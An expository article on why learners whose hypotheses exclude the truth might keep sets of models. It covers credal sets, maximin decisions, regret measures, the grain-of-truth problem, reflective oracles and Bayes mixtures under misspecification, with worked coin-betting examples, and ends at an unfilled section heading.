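# Non-realizability and bounded computation as reasons for learners to keep sets of models

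## What it means for a learner to keep a set of models

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is a program or person that uses past observations to predict what comes next or choose what to do. Most theories of learning give the learner a collection of candidate descriptions of its world at the start, and their guarantees assume that one of these is exactly right. Non-realizability means that none of them is. Any learner much smaller than its world should expect this, because an exact description would be too large for it to store or run. Some researchers respond by letting the learner use a set of probability distributions and judge each action by its result under the least favourable one. Others have it assign a single probability to each event, and look for either a collection of candidates wide enough to include the truth or guarantees that hold when the truth is missing.

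### Hypotheses, priors and sharp beliefs

A hypothesis is a candidate description that gives a probability to every observation the learner might make. One example is "the coin lands heads with chance 0.6 on each toss, whatever happened before", and another is the same sentence with 0.4. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of weights over its hypotheses that add up to one. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one again. The new weights are the posterior. Suppose a learner starts with a weight of 0.5 on each of the two coin hypotheses and sees one head. The products are 0.3 and 0.2, so the posterior puts 0.6 on the 0.6 coin and 0.4 on the 0.4 coin. Averaging the two chances with these weights, the learner gives heads a probability of 0.52 on the next toss.

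That average, the Bayes mixture, is a single number, so a learner with thousands of hypotheses still assigns one probability to each event. The tutorial *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains that a prior over environments amounts to one new environment. A belief is sharp if it consists of a single probability distribution. Doubt about which hypothesis is right does not by itself make a belief less sharp.

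The setting is realizable when the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses and has non-zero prior weight. Theorists call this a "grain of truth" in the prior. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls a prior misspecified if it gives the true environment no weight, and the setting is then non-realizable. If the coin really has a fixed chance of 0.6, the learner above is in a realizable setting. If the coin always comes up heads, tails, heads, tails, neither hypothesis is true. The forecast for heads then alternates between 0.50 and 0.52 forever, although every toss is perfectly predictable. On other sequences, a misspecified Bayesian does much worse.

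### Credal sets, lower expectations and maximin

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents a learner's uncertainty. It is closed, meaning it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one sharp opinion. The standard way to take in new evidence is to update every distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule. Removing the weights from the two coin hypotheses and adding all the mixtures between them gives the credal set in which the chance of heads lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with no value in that range more credible than another.

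With many distributions in play, a quantity $f$ has many expected values, and the two extremes serve as a summary. For a finite set of states, *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) defines them over a set $\mathcal{C}$ as

$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{C}}E_p[f],\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{C}}E_p[f].$$

The minimum expected value of a quantity over the set is its lower expectation. The lower expectations of all possible quantities determine a credal set, so a theorist can work with either. As Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, requiring the set to be closed and convex does not affect decisions, because adding the mixtures and boundary of any set does not change any worst-case expected reward.

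Maximin is the rule of choosing the action with the highest lower expectation. If $r(a,b)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $b$, the rule selects

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{C}}\ E_{b\sim p}[r(a,b)].$$

Suppose a ticket costs 0.55 and pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and the learner's credal set is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. If the chance of heads is $p$, buying the ticket gains $p-0.55$ on average. This ranges from $-0.15$ to $+0.05$ over the set, so the lower expectation is $-0.15$. A ticket on tails at the same price gains $0.45-p$ on average, which has the same range and so the same lower expectation. Declining gains 0 under every member of the set, so a maximin learner declines both tickets.

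A learner with the sharp belief 0.5 would decline them too, since it expects to lose 0.05 on either. The two learners differ when the price drops to 0.45. For any sharp probability $p$, the expected gains on the two tickets are $p-0.45$ and $0.55-p$. These add up to 0.10, so at least one is positive and the learner buys that ticket. Under the credal set, each ticket still has a negative lower expectation, $-0.05$, so a maximin learner turns down either ticket offered alone. It would accept the pair, which costs 0.90 and pays 1 for certain. It would also accept one ticket chosen by a fair coin flip, because the expected gain is 0.05 for every probability in the interval. Kosoy observes that a randomised choice can beat every fixed choice by the maximin standard, which never happens under a sharp belief.

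People price some bets this way. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Subjects typically value a \$100 bet on red as much as a \$100 bet on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less on the unknown urn. No single probability for red produces these prices, because it would make the red and black bets on each urn worth exactly \$100 together. An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 does produce them, by making each bet on the unknown urn worth \$40. The pattern has other explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that subjects suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage, which is compatible with sharp probabilities.

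### Three kinds of regret

Learning theorists measure a learner by its regret, which is how much less total reward it earns than a benchmark does. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal when the truth may lie outside the learner's hypotheses.

An environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history and action, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions from the history so far. The classical benchmark is the best policy for the true environment, so that after $T$ rounds with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_T$ the regret is

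$$\max_{\pi'}E_{\mu,\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]-E_{\mu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

Hindsight regret compares the learner with the best fixed rival on the same sequence. If $r_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the action taken, it is

$$\max_{a}E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a)\Big]-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_t)\Big].$$

The rival can be a fixed policy or a fixed forecaster instead of a fixed action. The usual score for forecasters is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Hindsight regret is then the learner's loss minus the rival's. A bound on hindsight regret that assumes nothing about how the data arise is called an agnostic guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call such guarantees the usual response to non-realizable problems.

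Maximin regret, the measure that Kosoy and Pathak use instead, needs a hypothesis that is itself a set. Let the true hypothesis $h^*$ attach to each action $x$ a credal set $h^*(x)$ of distributions over outcomes $y$. The best worst-case value available to someone who knows $h^*$, and the regret against it, are

$$V^*=\max_x\ \min_{P\in h^*(x)}E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],\qquad R_T=T\,V^*-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

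The ticket example shows how the three differ. Suppose the price is 0.55 for 100 tosses, the true hypothesis is that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 on each toss, and the learner declines every time.

| Actual chance of heads | Regret against the best policy for the true environment | Hindsight regret | Maximin regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on all 100 tosses | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.6 on the first 50 tosses, 0.4 on the last 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

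When the chance of heads stays at 0.6, buying heads every time earns 5 on average, which is both the best policy and the best fixed action. When the chance switches halfway, a policy that switches with it still earns 5, but always buying heads or always buying tails loses 5, so no fixed action beats declining. Maximin regret is zero in both rows because $V^*$ is zero.

A learner that never buys a winning ticket can have zero regret, but the standard becomes stricter as hypotheses are added to its class, because several set-valued hypotheses can be true at once. If the chance is always 0.6, then "between 0.58 and 0.6" is also true, and someone who knew it could guarantee an average gain of 0.03 per toss. A learner with that narrower hypothesis in its class has a maximin regret of 3 if it sits out 100 tosses. Appel and Kosoy (2025) state in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*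 that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis in its class will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

### Where the set can sit

An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 can mean quite different things, depending on its place in the account of the learner.

The set may be part of a single hypothesis. A set-valued hypothesis fixes some regularities and leaves the rest open. For example, it might put a coin's chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 on each toss without specifying where in that range. In the game that Kosoy and Pathak define, an adversary fixes the true hypothesis at the start. In each round the learner picks an action, the adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis attaches to that action, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The adversary can pick a different distribution every time. Theorists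 often call this player "Nature". It stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves open, so there need not be a real opponent. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot for which fixed probability distributions describe the movement of objects fairly well, while only a set of distributions can describe how people behave, partly because people react to the robot in ways that are hard to predict. More tosses do not narrow an interval like the coin's, because there may be no steady chance of heads to estimate. Data can only favour one set-valued hypothesis over another, such as 0.4 to 0.6 over 0.7 to 0.9.

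The interval may instead describe the learner's knowledge of a coin whose chance is fixed. Then one member of the set is true, and data shrink the set around it. Statisticians call the models that the data have not yet ruled out a confidence set, and they construct it to contain the truth with high probability. Its width typically falls with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many tosses make the interval about a tenth as wide. Kosoy describes a standard algorithm whose confidence set is an ellipsoid around a least-squares estimate. The algorithm picks the action that looks best under the most favourable model in the set, the reverse of maximin, because an optimistic mistake yields information. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard work on imprecise probability, distinguished a correct but unknown probability from a belief that is itself indeterminate.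 In the indeterminate case, the learner does not assume that any member of the set is the right one.

Some learners store no set of models, and the set appears only in the theorem about them. In one classical problem, rewards are linear in the features of an action, but the linear rule may change every round. A known theorem gives a single policy whose hindsight regret over $N$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{N\ln N}$, whatever rule nature uses to choose the rewards. The theorem covers an enormous set of environments but does not require the policy to represent that set. In a mixed case, Appel and Kosoy use set-valued hypotheses, yet they can treat the learner's running estimate as one ordinary distribution when they prove upper bounds on regret.

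Finally, the interval may come from an unfinished calculation. Suppose the chance of heads is the sum of a long list of terms, and the learner has the whole list. It has added up terms worth 0.4 and knows that the rest total between 0 and 0.2, so the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It can narrow this interval by adding more terms, without observing more tosses. Philosophers disagree about how much imprecision is of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of precise probabilities hold that people lack them only because of limits on computation and introspection, while their opponents think that even an agent without those limits might lack them when the evidence is poor.

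### Who holds which position

The orthodox view in philosophy is that a rational belief is one probability function. Elga defends it in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, and in learning theory it takes the form of the Bayesian mixture. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build agents that hold such a mixture over whole universes, themselves included. They rely on the result that predictions converge to the truth when the prior has a grain of truth, and they construct a class that has one while still covering every computable universe. Other philosophers represent belief by a set of functions, and Chandler names Isaac Levi and Walley as champions of this approach. James Joyce holds that the proper response to ambiguous evidence is to refrain from precise probabilities. Sets are also used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent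 learns from rewards. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy start from the robust Markov decision process, a model in which nature picks the distribution of each next state from a set. Kosoy's own framework is infra-Bayesianism, which she set out in a series of posts written with Appel. She said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that its purpose is to deal with non-realizability. Its hypotheses are sets and its decision rule is maximin, but *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) distinguishes it from the older tradition of Levi and Walley because its beliefs attach a numerical offset to each probability component.

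## Why a learner's hypotheses leave out the truth

The case for keeping sets of models starts from the claim that a learner's hypotheses do not include its true environment. One argument for this is that the world is larger than the learner. The other two concern learners that are part of the world they predict and learners that predict each other. All three arguments depend on how much the learner can compute, and theorists have avoided them by defining idealised learners with more computing power than any real machine has.

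### The world is larger than the learner

A prior's weights add up to one, so at most ten hypotheses can have a weight of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. All the hypotheses with non-zero weight therefore fit in a single list. No list contains every infinite sequence of heads and tails, so every prior gives zero weight to almost all of them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about games, where the class of all strategies is sure to contain the opponent's, but it is usually impossible to define a useful prior over it.

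All computer programs fit in a single list, so a prior can cover every world that a program could simulate. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, uses such a prior and gives shorter programs more weight, but no computer can run it. A Bayesian learner that runs on a computer has to calculate the probability that each of its hypotheses gave to each new observation. Its hypotheses must therefore take little computation, and an exact simulation of the physical world would take too much. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, because all of their hypotheses do. A hypothesis that takes little computation may still be a good enough approximation, so the argument shows that the truth is missing but not how much this matters.

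### A learner that is part of its environment

If the environment includes the computer on which the learner runs, an exact description of the environment has to include the learner's future behaviour. Kosoy objects that the learner might listen to a prediction of what it will do and then do the opposite.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) gives the objection as a program. If a procedure could take any program and correctly return the digit, 0 or 1, that the program will output, then a program could run this procedure on itself and output the other digit. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it cannot exist.

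Kosoy also gave a version based on size, in which an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses and so is too big to be one of them. Size here has to mean the amount of computation, not the length of the description, because a program can contain its own complete source code. But the learner can't find out what that code will do by running a copy of itself, because each copy would have to run another, without end.

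The argument assumes a definite prediction. A forecast that the contrary program will output 1 with probability one half can be correct if the program really chooses at random. The attempts to put the truth back into the prior depend on this exception.

### Two learners that predict each other

Two players who try to predict each other by simulation also never finish, because the first must simulate the second simulating the first, and so on. Game theorists have studied this problem of mutual prediction without relying on simulation.

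Suppose two players repeatedly play a game whose rules they know. Each has a prior over a class of strategies that the other might be using, and plays a Bayes-optimal strategy, one that earns the most on average given that prior. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each player's prior gives non-zero weight to the strategy the other is actually using, the players learn to predict each other. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

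The condition is hard to satisfy because the opponent also plays a Bayes-optimal strategy, which may not be in the learner's class. The grain-of-truth problem is to construct a class that contains many strategies, including those that are Bayes-optimal for players whose priors are over that class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of strategies that contains a best reply to opponents drawn from the same class. The strategies are for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in the current round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy cooperates until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. One strategy has no set round, so it never defects first. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect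 from then on, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, the best reply is to cooperate until the risk of an imminent defection becomes too high, and then defect. Some strategy in the class already plays this way.

The class stops working if it also includes tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Suppose a player has defected and the opponent has defected in return. The opponent might be playing tit for tat, so a patient player might cooperate for one round to see if cooperation resumes, and go back to defecting if it does not. No strategy in the enlarged class behaves like this.

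Adding the missing strategy does not solve the problem in general. Meulemans and colleagues explain that including the first player's optimal strategy in the second player's class changes the second player's beliefs, and may therefore change the second player's optimal strategy. This new strategy may be missing from the first player's class, and adding it there changes the first player's optimal strategy. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class that already contains the strategies that are optimal given beliefs over that class.

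John Nachbar proved in 1997 that many natural classes cannot be fixed points. The game of matching pennies shows the difficulty. Each player shows one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ. If both players used deterministic strategies and predicted each other perfectly, the first could always match and the second could always avoid a match, which is impossible. So when both strategies are deterministic, at least one player must predict wrongly or fail to act on a correct prediction.

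Nachbar's theorem covers repeated games in which, roughly, no action is always at least as good as the others and a player loses by having to move first. In the summary by Wyeth and colleagues, no class of strategies for such a game can have all four of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
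- Each player always has a nearly optimal reply within the class.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised one gives at least some fixed probability.

If any strategy that does well against everything in a class must lie outside that class, two players using such strategies cannot both be in a realizable setting. Kosoy and Pathak illustrate this with Alice and Bob. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's must be outside it, so at least one player's hypotheses leave out the strategy they are trying to learn.

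### Hypotheses that are too hard to compute

The size argument relies on the claim that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, which *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls irreflexivity. A commenter on the post offered a counterexample.

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. A clique is a group of points that are all joined to each other, and an independent set is a group in which no two points are joined. Suppose a learner can submit any graph and receive a number. The learner knows that the number is either always the size of the graph's largest clique or always the size of its largest independent set, but not which. There is no known efficient way to compute either number for graphs in general. The learner can still find out which rule applies with one query, by submitting a graph of $n$ points in which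 every pair is joined. The answer is $n$ if the rule is the largest clique and 1 if it is the largest independent set.

The claim is therefore false as stated. The learner could not compute either of its two hypotheses efficiently, but it identified the true one by choosing a question for which each hypothesis's answer was obvious. It still cannot use the true hypothesis to predict the number for a large, irregular graph. It also cannot update its beliefs by Bayes' rule after seeing such a graph with its number, because that requires computing what each hypothesis predicted.

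A reply to the comment conceded the point but called it "mostly immaterial". It argued that, outside contrived examples, classes that are feasible to learn rarely contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. According to the reply, it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. People build learning algorithms because they do not already know most of what the algorithm has to find out, so the class has to be very broad and can contain little specific information. This is a persuasive reason to expect non-realizability in practice, but it is a judgement about which classes people can build and does not prove that the truth must be missing.

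### Putting the truth back

An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it might be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. *Reflective Oracles* proves that such oracles exist, and Leike and colleagues used them to build a class with a grain of truth.

Each question to the oracle names a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ and $\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)$ be the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0 when it can consult the oracle $O$, and let $O(T,x,p)$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle is reflective if

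$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=1,\qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=0.$$

When $p$ is exactly the probability of a 1, neither condition applies and the oracle may answer at random. It may also do so when the program might run forever without any output.

This freedom lets the oracle answer consistently even about a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs each digit half the time.

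Leike and colleagues take as their class every environment that a program with access to a particular reflective oracle can generate. They prove that the Bayesian mixture over this class is itself in the class. They also prove that a program with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy. To choose between two actions, it constructs another program whose probability of outputting 1 is

$$\tfrac12\big(V(\text{first action})-V(\text{second action})+1\big),$$

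where $V$ is the expected value of taking an action and acting optimally afterwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. A yes means that the first action is at least as good, and a no means the same of the second. If the two are equally good, the oracle may choose at random. An environment made up of a computable game and other Bayesian agents of this kind is therefore also in the class, so each agent's prior has a grain of truth.

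The class avoids Nachbar's theorem because it lacks the property about deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy in the class that, in round $t$, queries the oracle for what the $t$-th program on a list would do and then takes a different action. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one takes an action in some round that this strategy would never take in that round.

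No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that one of them is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. Nobody can tell at any given time how close the guesses are. The program goes through a list of all possible questions, looking for consistent answers to the first, then to the first two, and so on, using finer probabilities at each stage. Each stage takes finite time to check, and the program revises its earlier answers whenever it cannot extend them. Reflective oracles are therefore weaker than a halting oracle, which can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

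A grain of truth makes a learner's predictions accurate along the path it follows, but the learner may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. Each agent's prior makes it nearly certain that departing from a particular policy will bring zero reward forever. One agent repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The second agent wins only a third of the time. It could win every round by showing the opposite of the first agent's predictable pattern, but it never tries anything else. Leike and colleagues prove that agents do converge to near-equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling. An agent using this method explores because it picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and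 then picks again.

The result by Kalai and Lehrer is about agents that know the game and simply play Bayes-optimal strategies. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, say that the earlier work did not fully formulate or prove a solution for that case. They give one for all computable infinitely repeated games and extend the Thompson sampling result to games with more than two actions. Their strategies can also be limit-computable.

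Their proofs depend on exact ties, because a Bayes-optimal player randomises only between actions of equal value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if a small random real number is added to each reward, ties almost never occur, and players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow arbitrary real numbers, since their class is countable, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. This answers the formal objection, but it means that the players' convergence relies on the oracle to coordinate them. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players consult the same oracle, although they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

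Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to their agents that model whole universes, and introduce a different oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about one particular Bayesian mixture over all programs that can consult it, rather than about individual programs. A program that runs forever without output adds nothing to this mixture, whereas a reflective oracle can assign such a program's missing probability arbitrarily. They prove that the inductor exists and that the resulting class contains the computable universes as well as universes in which agents use the inductor.

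The new oracle requires all agents that use it to share a prior. Each agent can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Even so, each action can involve an infinite amount of computation. Agents that always plan the same number of steps ahead need an extra condition to reach equilibrium, and Meulemans and colleagues show that it does not hold for mixtures of the Solomonoff type. Agents that plan further ahead over time do not need this condition.

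Researchers disagree about whether this solves the grain-of-truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues call their solution "formal and general", while Kosoy and Pathak (2026) say that the problem of finding a general and natural class "remains open" despite progress with reflective oracles. The two assessments are compatible if a solution has to work for learners that run on real computers. Such a learner can only approximate the oracle, and at any finite time the size of its error is unknown.

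## Bayesian mixtures when no hypothesis is true

Without a reflective oracle, a learner's prior will usually leave out the truth. If the learner only has to forecast and is scored by log loss, the Bayes mixture still has an agnostic guarantee with a short proof. This guarantee is the best argument for the mixture in a non-realizable setting, but it is much less useful to a learner that bets on its forecasts or cares about a different score.

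### A bound that holds on every sequence

Let the hypotheses be $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ with prior weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$, and write $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ outcomes. The mixture $\xi$ gives this sequence the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it. No term in the average is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

$$\xi(x_{1:n})=\sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x_{1:n})\ \ge\ w_i\,\mu_i(x_{1:n}).$$

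The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each outcome in turn. The negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is the forecaster's total log loss. If $L_n$ stands for the total log loss after $n$ outcomes, then

$$L_n(\xi)\ \le\ L_n(\mu_i)+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The extra term depends only on the prior weight, not on $n$. If a learner puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two coins, its total loss never exceeds the better coin's by more than $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, however many flips it sees. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million, the extra loss is at most 13.8. Large classes therefore add little loss, and in the long run the learner's average loss per outcome is no worse than that of its best hypothesis.

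The derivation does not involve the true environment, so the bound holds even if an opponent who knows the learner's forecasts picks each outcome to increase the learner's loss. The derivation relies on total log loss being the negative logarithm of a product of probabilities. For other losses, learners use a related method called exponential weights.

Solomonoff induction gives a program of $k$ bits a weight of roughly $2^{-k}$, so its total log loss is at most about $k\ln 2$ more than that of any forecasting program of that length. Solomonoff proved that if a $k$-bit program generates the data, the expected total squared error of the forecasts over an infinite sequence is at most $\tfrac12 k\ln 2$ plus a constant.

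### Rules that govern only some of the data

Solomonoff's theorem assumes a computable source for the whole sequence, which is often too strong an assumption. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but a realistic source of films would be very complex. In a sequence where each film file is followed by its label, only the labels follow a simple rule.

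The standard test case is a sequence of bits in which every even bit copies the odd bit before it, and the odd bits are arbitrary. The log-loss bound does not guarantee that the mixture learns to copy. The class contains a hypothesis that copies on the even bits and gives each odd bit a probability of one half, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most a constant. But because the bound limits only the total, the mixture might predict the odd bits better than chance and lose that gain by predicting the even bits badly.

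Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that Solomonoff induction learns to copy. More generally, if a computable rule makes predictions at some positions and is always right, the probability that the learner gives to the correct bit at those positions tends to 1, even if no program could produce the other bits. The theorem applies to the normalised version of the method, which rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1. In the original version they add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a copying sequence on which the original version's probability for the correct even bit keeps falling back below some fixed value less than 1.

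The proof by Lattimore and colleagues relies on a result that other mathematicians had communicated privately, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of it. They give a different argument, which shows that the squared errors on the bits fixed by the rule have a finite sum, so the errors must shrink to zero. For some rules, the sum of the unsquared errors over $N$ bits can grow at least about as fast as $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$, which rules out the constant bound that Lattimore and colleagues had thought possible. The bound on the sum of squared errors is exponential in the length of the rule's program, but for classification rules with a fixed limit on running time it is only roughly the cube of that length.

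The problem is still open in its noisy version, where the rule gives a probability, such as "each even bit copies the one before it with chance 0.9". Lattimore and colleagues listed this version as an open question. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves convergence for a mixture over programs that can consult a reflective oracle, but states that this does not resolve the question for the ordinary method.

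Kusum's proof uses the oracle to close the gap in the log-loss argument. Programs with the oracle, unlike ordinary programs, can compute the mixture's own forecasts, so the class contains a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the mixture everywhere else. This hypothesis and the mixture have identical losses on the bits the rule doesn't govern. The constant bound on the difference between their total losses then applies to the governed bits alone, so the mixture's gains on other bits can't offset its errors on these.

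The same method works for a set-valued hypothesis that gives only an interval for the chance of each bit. The comparison hypothesis takes the mixture's forecast and, if it lies outside the interval, moves it to the nearest end. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the forecast to the interval at step $t$, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that computes the intervals. Kusum proves that, for any source that respects the intervals,

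$$2\,E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^2\Big]\le (K+C)\ln 2,$$

where $C$ is a constant. So if a coin's chance of heads wanders between 0.4 and 0.6 in any way at all, this sharp forecaster's probabilities end up in or very near that range. It learns the regularity without a hypothesis for how the chance moves, though it needs a reflective oracle to do so.

This mixture is also calibrated on every sequence, which means roughly that outcomes it gives a probability near 0.6 occur about 60% of the time. If they occurred only half the time, some hypothesis in the class would make the same forecasts as the mixture except for lower ones near 0.6, and its total log loss would fall below the mixture's by an ever-growing amount, which the log-loss bound rules out. This argument doesn't apply to a learner with a small class, because the class has no hypotheses that correct the learner's own mistakes.

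### The posterior settles on the nearest hypothesis

Suppose that the outcomes are independent draws from a distribution $\mu$ that is not among the learner's hypotheses. The relative entropy

$$D(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\sum_x \mu(x)\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}$$

is the extra log loss per outcome, on average, of a forecaster who uses $\nu$ when the truth is $\mu$. With each outcome, the logarithm of the posterior odds between two hypotheses changes by the difference in their log losses. Over many outcomes the log-odds therefore grow at an average rate equal to the difference in relative entropy, and the weight of the more distant hypothesis shrinks exponentially.

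Robert Berk proved a general theorem of this kind in 1966. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) describes its modern form, in which the posterior concentrates, under suitable conditions, around the hypothesis with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. The learner therefore finds the truth if the class contains it, since the relative entropy is then zero, and otherwise becomes just as certain of the closest false hypothesis.

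Suppose the learner starts with equal weight on the 0.4 and 0.6 coins, but the real coin is fair. Both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, with a relative entropy of about 0.02, so the log-odds between them have no steady drift. Each head adds $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.405$ to the log-odds in favour of the 0.6 coin, and each tail subtracts the same amount. After 10,000 flips, the number of heads minus the number of tails has a standard deviation of 100, so an excess of 100 heads is unsurprising. That excess gives log-odds of about 40.5, or odds of about $4\times10^{17}$ to one, which makes the learner practically certain that the chance of heads is 0.6. An excess of 100 tails would have made it equally certain of 0.4.

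The learner now buys the heads ticket at 0.55, expecting to gain 0.05 but losing 0.05 on average. An excess of three heads or three tails is enough to raise its forecast for the leading side above 0.55, so it starts buying early. Over the first 10,000 rounds, it declines both tickets about 400 times on average and buys one in the other 9,600, losing about 480 in total. The maximin learner, which declines both tickets, would lose nothing.

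The log-loss bound still holds. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 flips, the 0.6 coin has a total log loss of 7,115, and the mixture's is only 0.7 higher. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has a loss of 6,931, but the bound compares the mixture only with hypotheses in its class. A sharp learner could avoid the problem by adding a fair coin to its hypotheses, and would then soon stop buying tickets. The example counts against small classes, and a defender of mixtures can reasonably reply that nobody should use them.

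### A pattern that no coin can fit

Adding more coins does not always help. Laplace's rule is the Bayes mixture that starts with equal weight on every chance of heads between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ on the next flip. Suppose the data come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each run, about two thirds of all the flips so far match that run, so Laplace's rule gives the same outcome a probability of about 2/3 on the next flip, when a run of the opposite outcome begins.

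After nine runs, or 511 flips, the posterior mean for the chance of heads is 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.021. The next 512 flips are all tails. Over the ten runs (1,023 flips), a learner that guesses the likelier side under Laplace's rule is wrong 341 times and has no preference 10 times. A hypothesis that predicts each flip will match the last one is wrong nine times, or ten if it also misses the first flip, when there is no earlier flip to go by.

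| Forecaster | Total log loss over 1,023 flips |
|---|---|
| Gives heads 0.5 every time | 709 |
| Laplace's rule | 654 |
| Best fixed chance of heads in hindsight (1/3) | 651 |
| Gives a repeat of the last flip 0.99 | 52 |

Laplace's rule ends with a total loss only about 3 higher than the best coin's, but every coin predicts these data poorly. If the learner had started with a weight of 0.001 on the repeating hypothesis, its total loss would have been at most 59, because $\ln 1000$ is about 6.9. This bound is a strong reason to include as many hypotheses as the learner has the compute to run, but it doesn't help when the data follow a pattern that the class lacks.

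### When a low log loss goes with bad predictions

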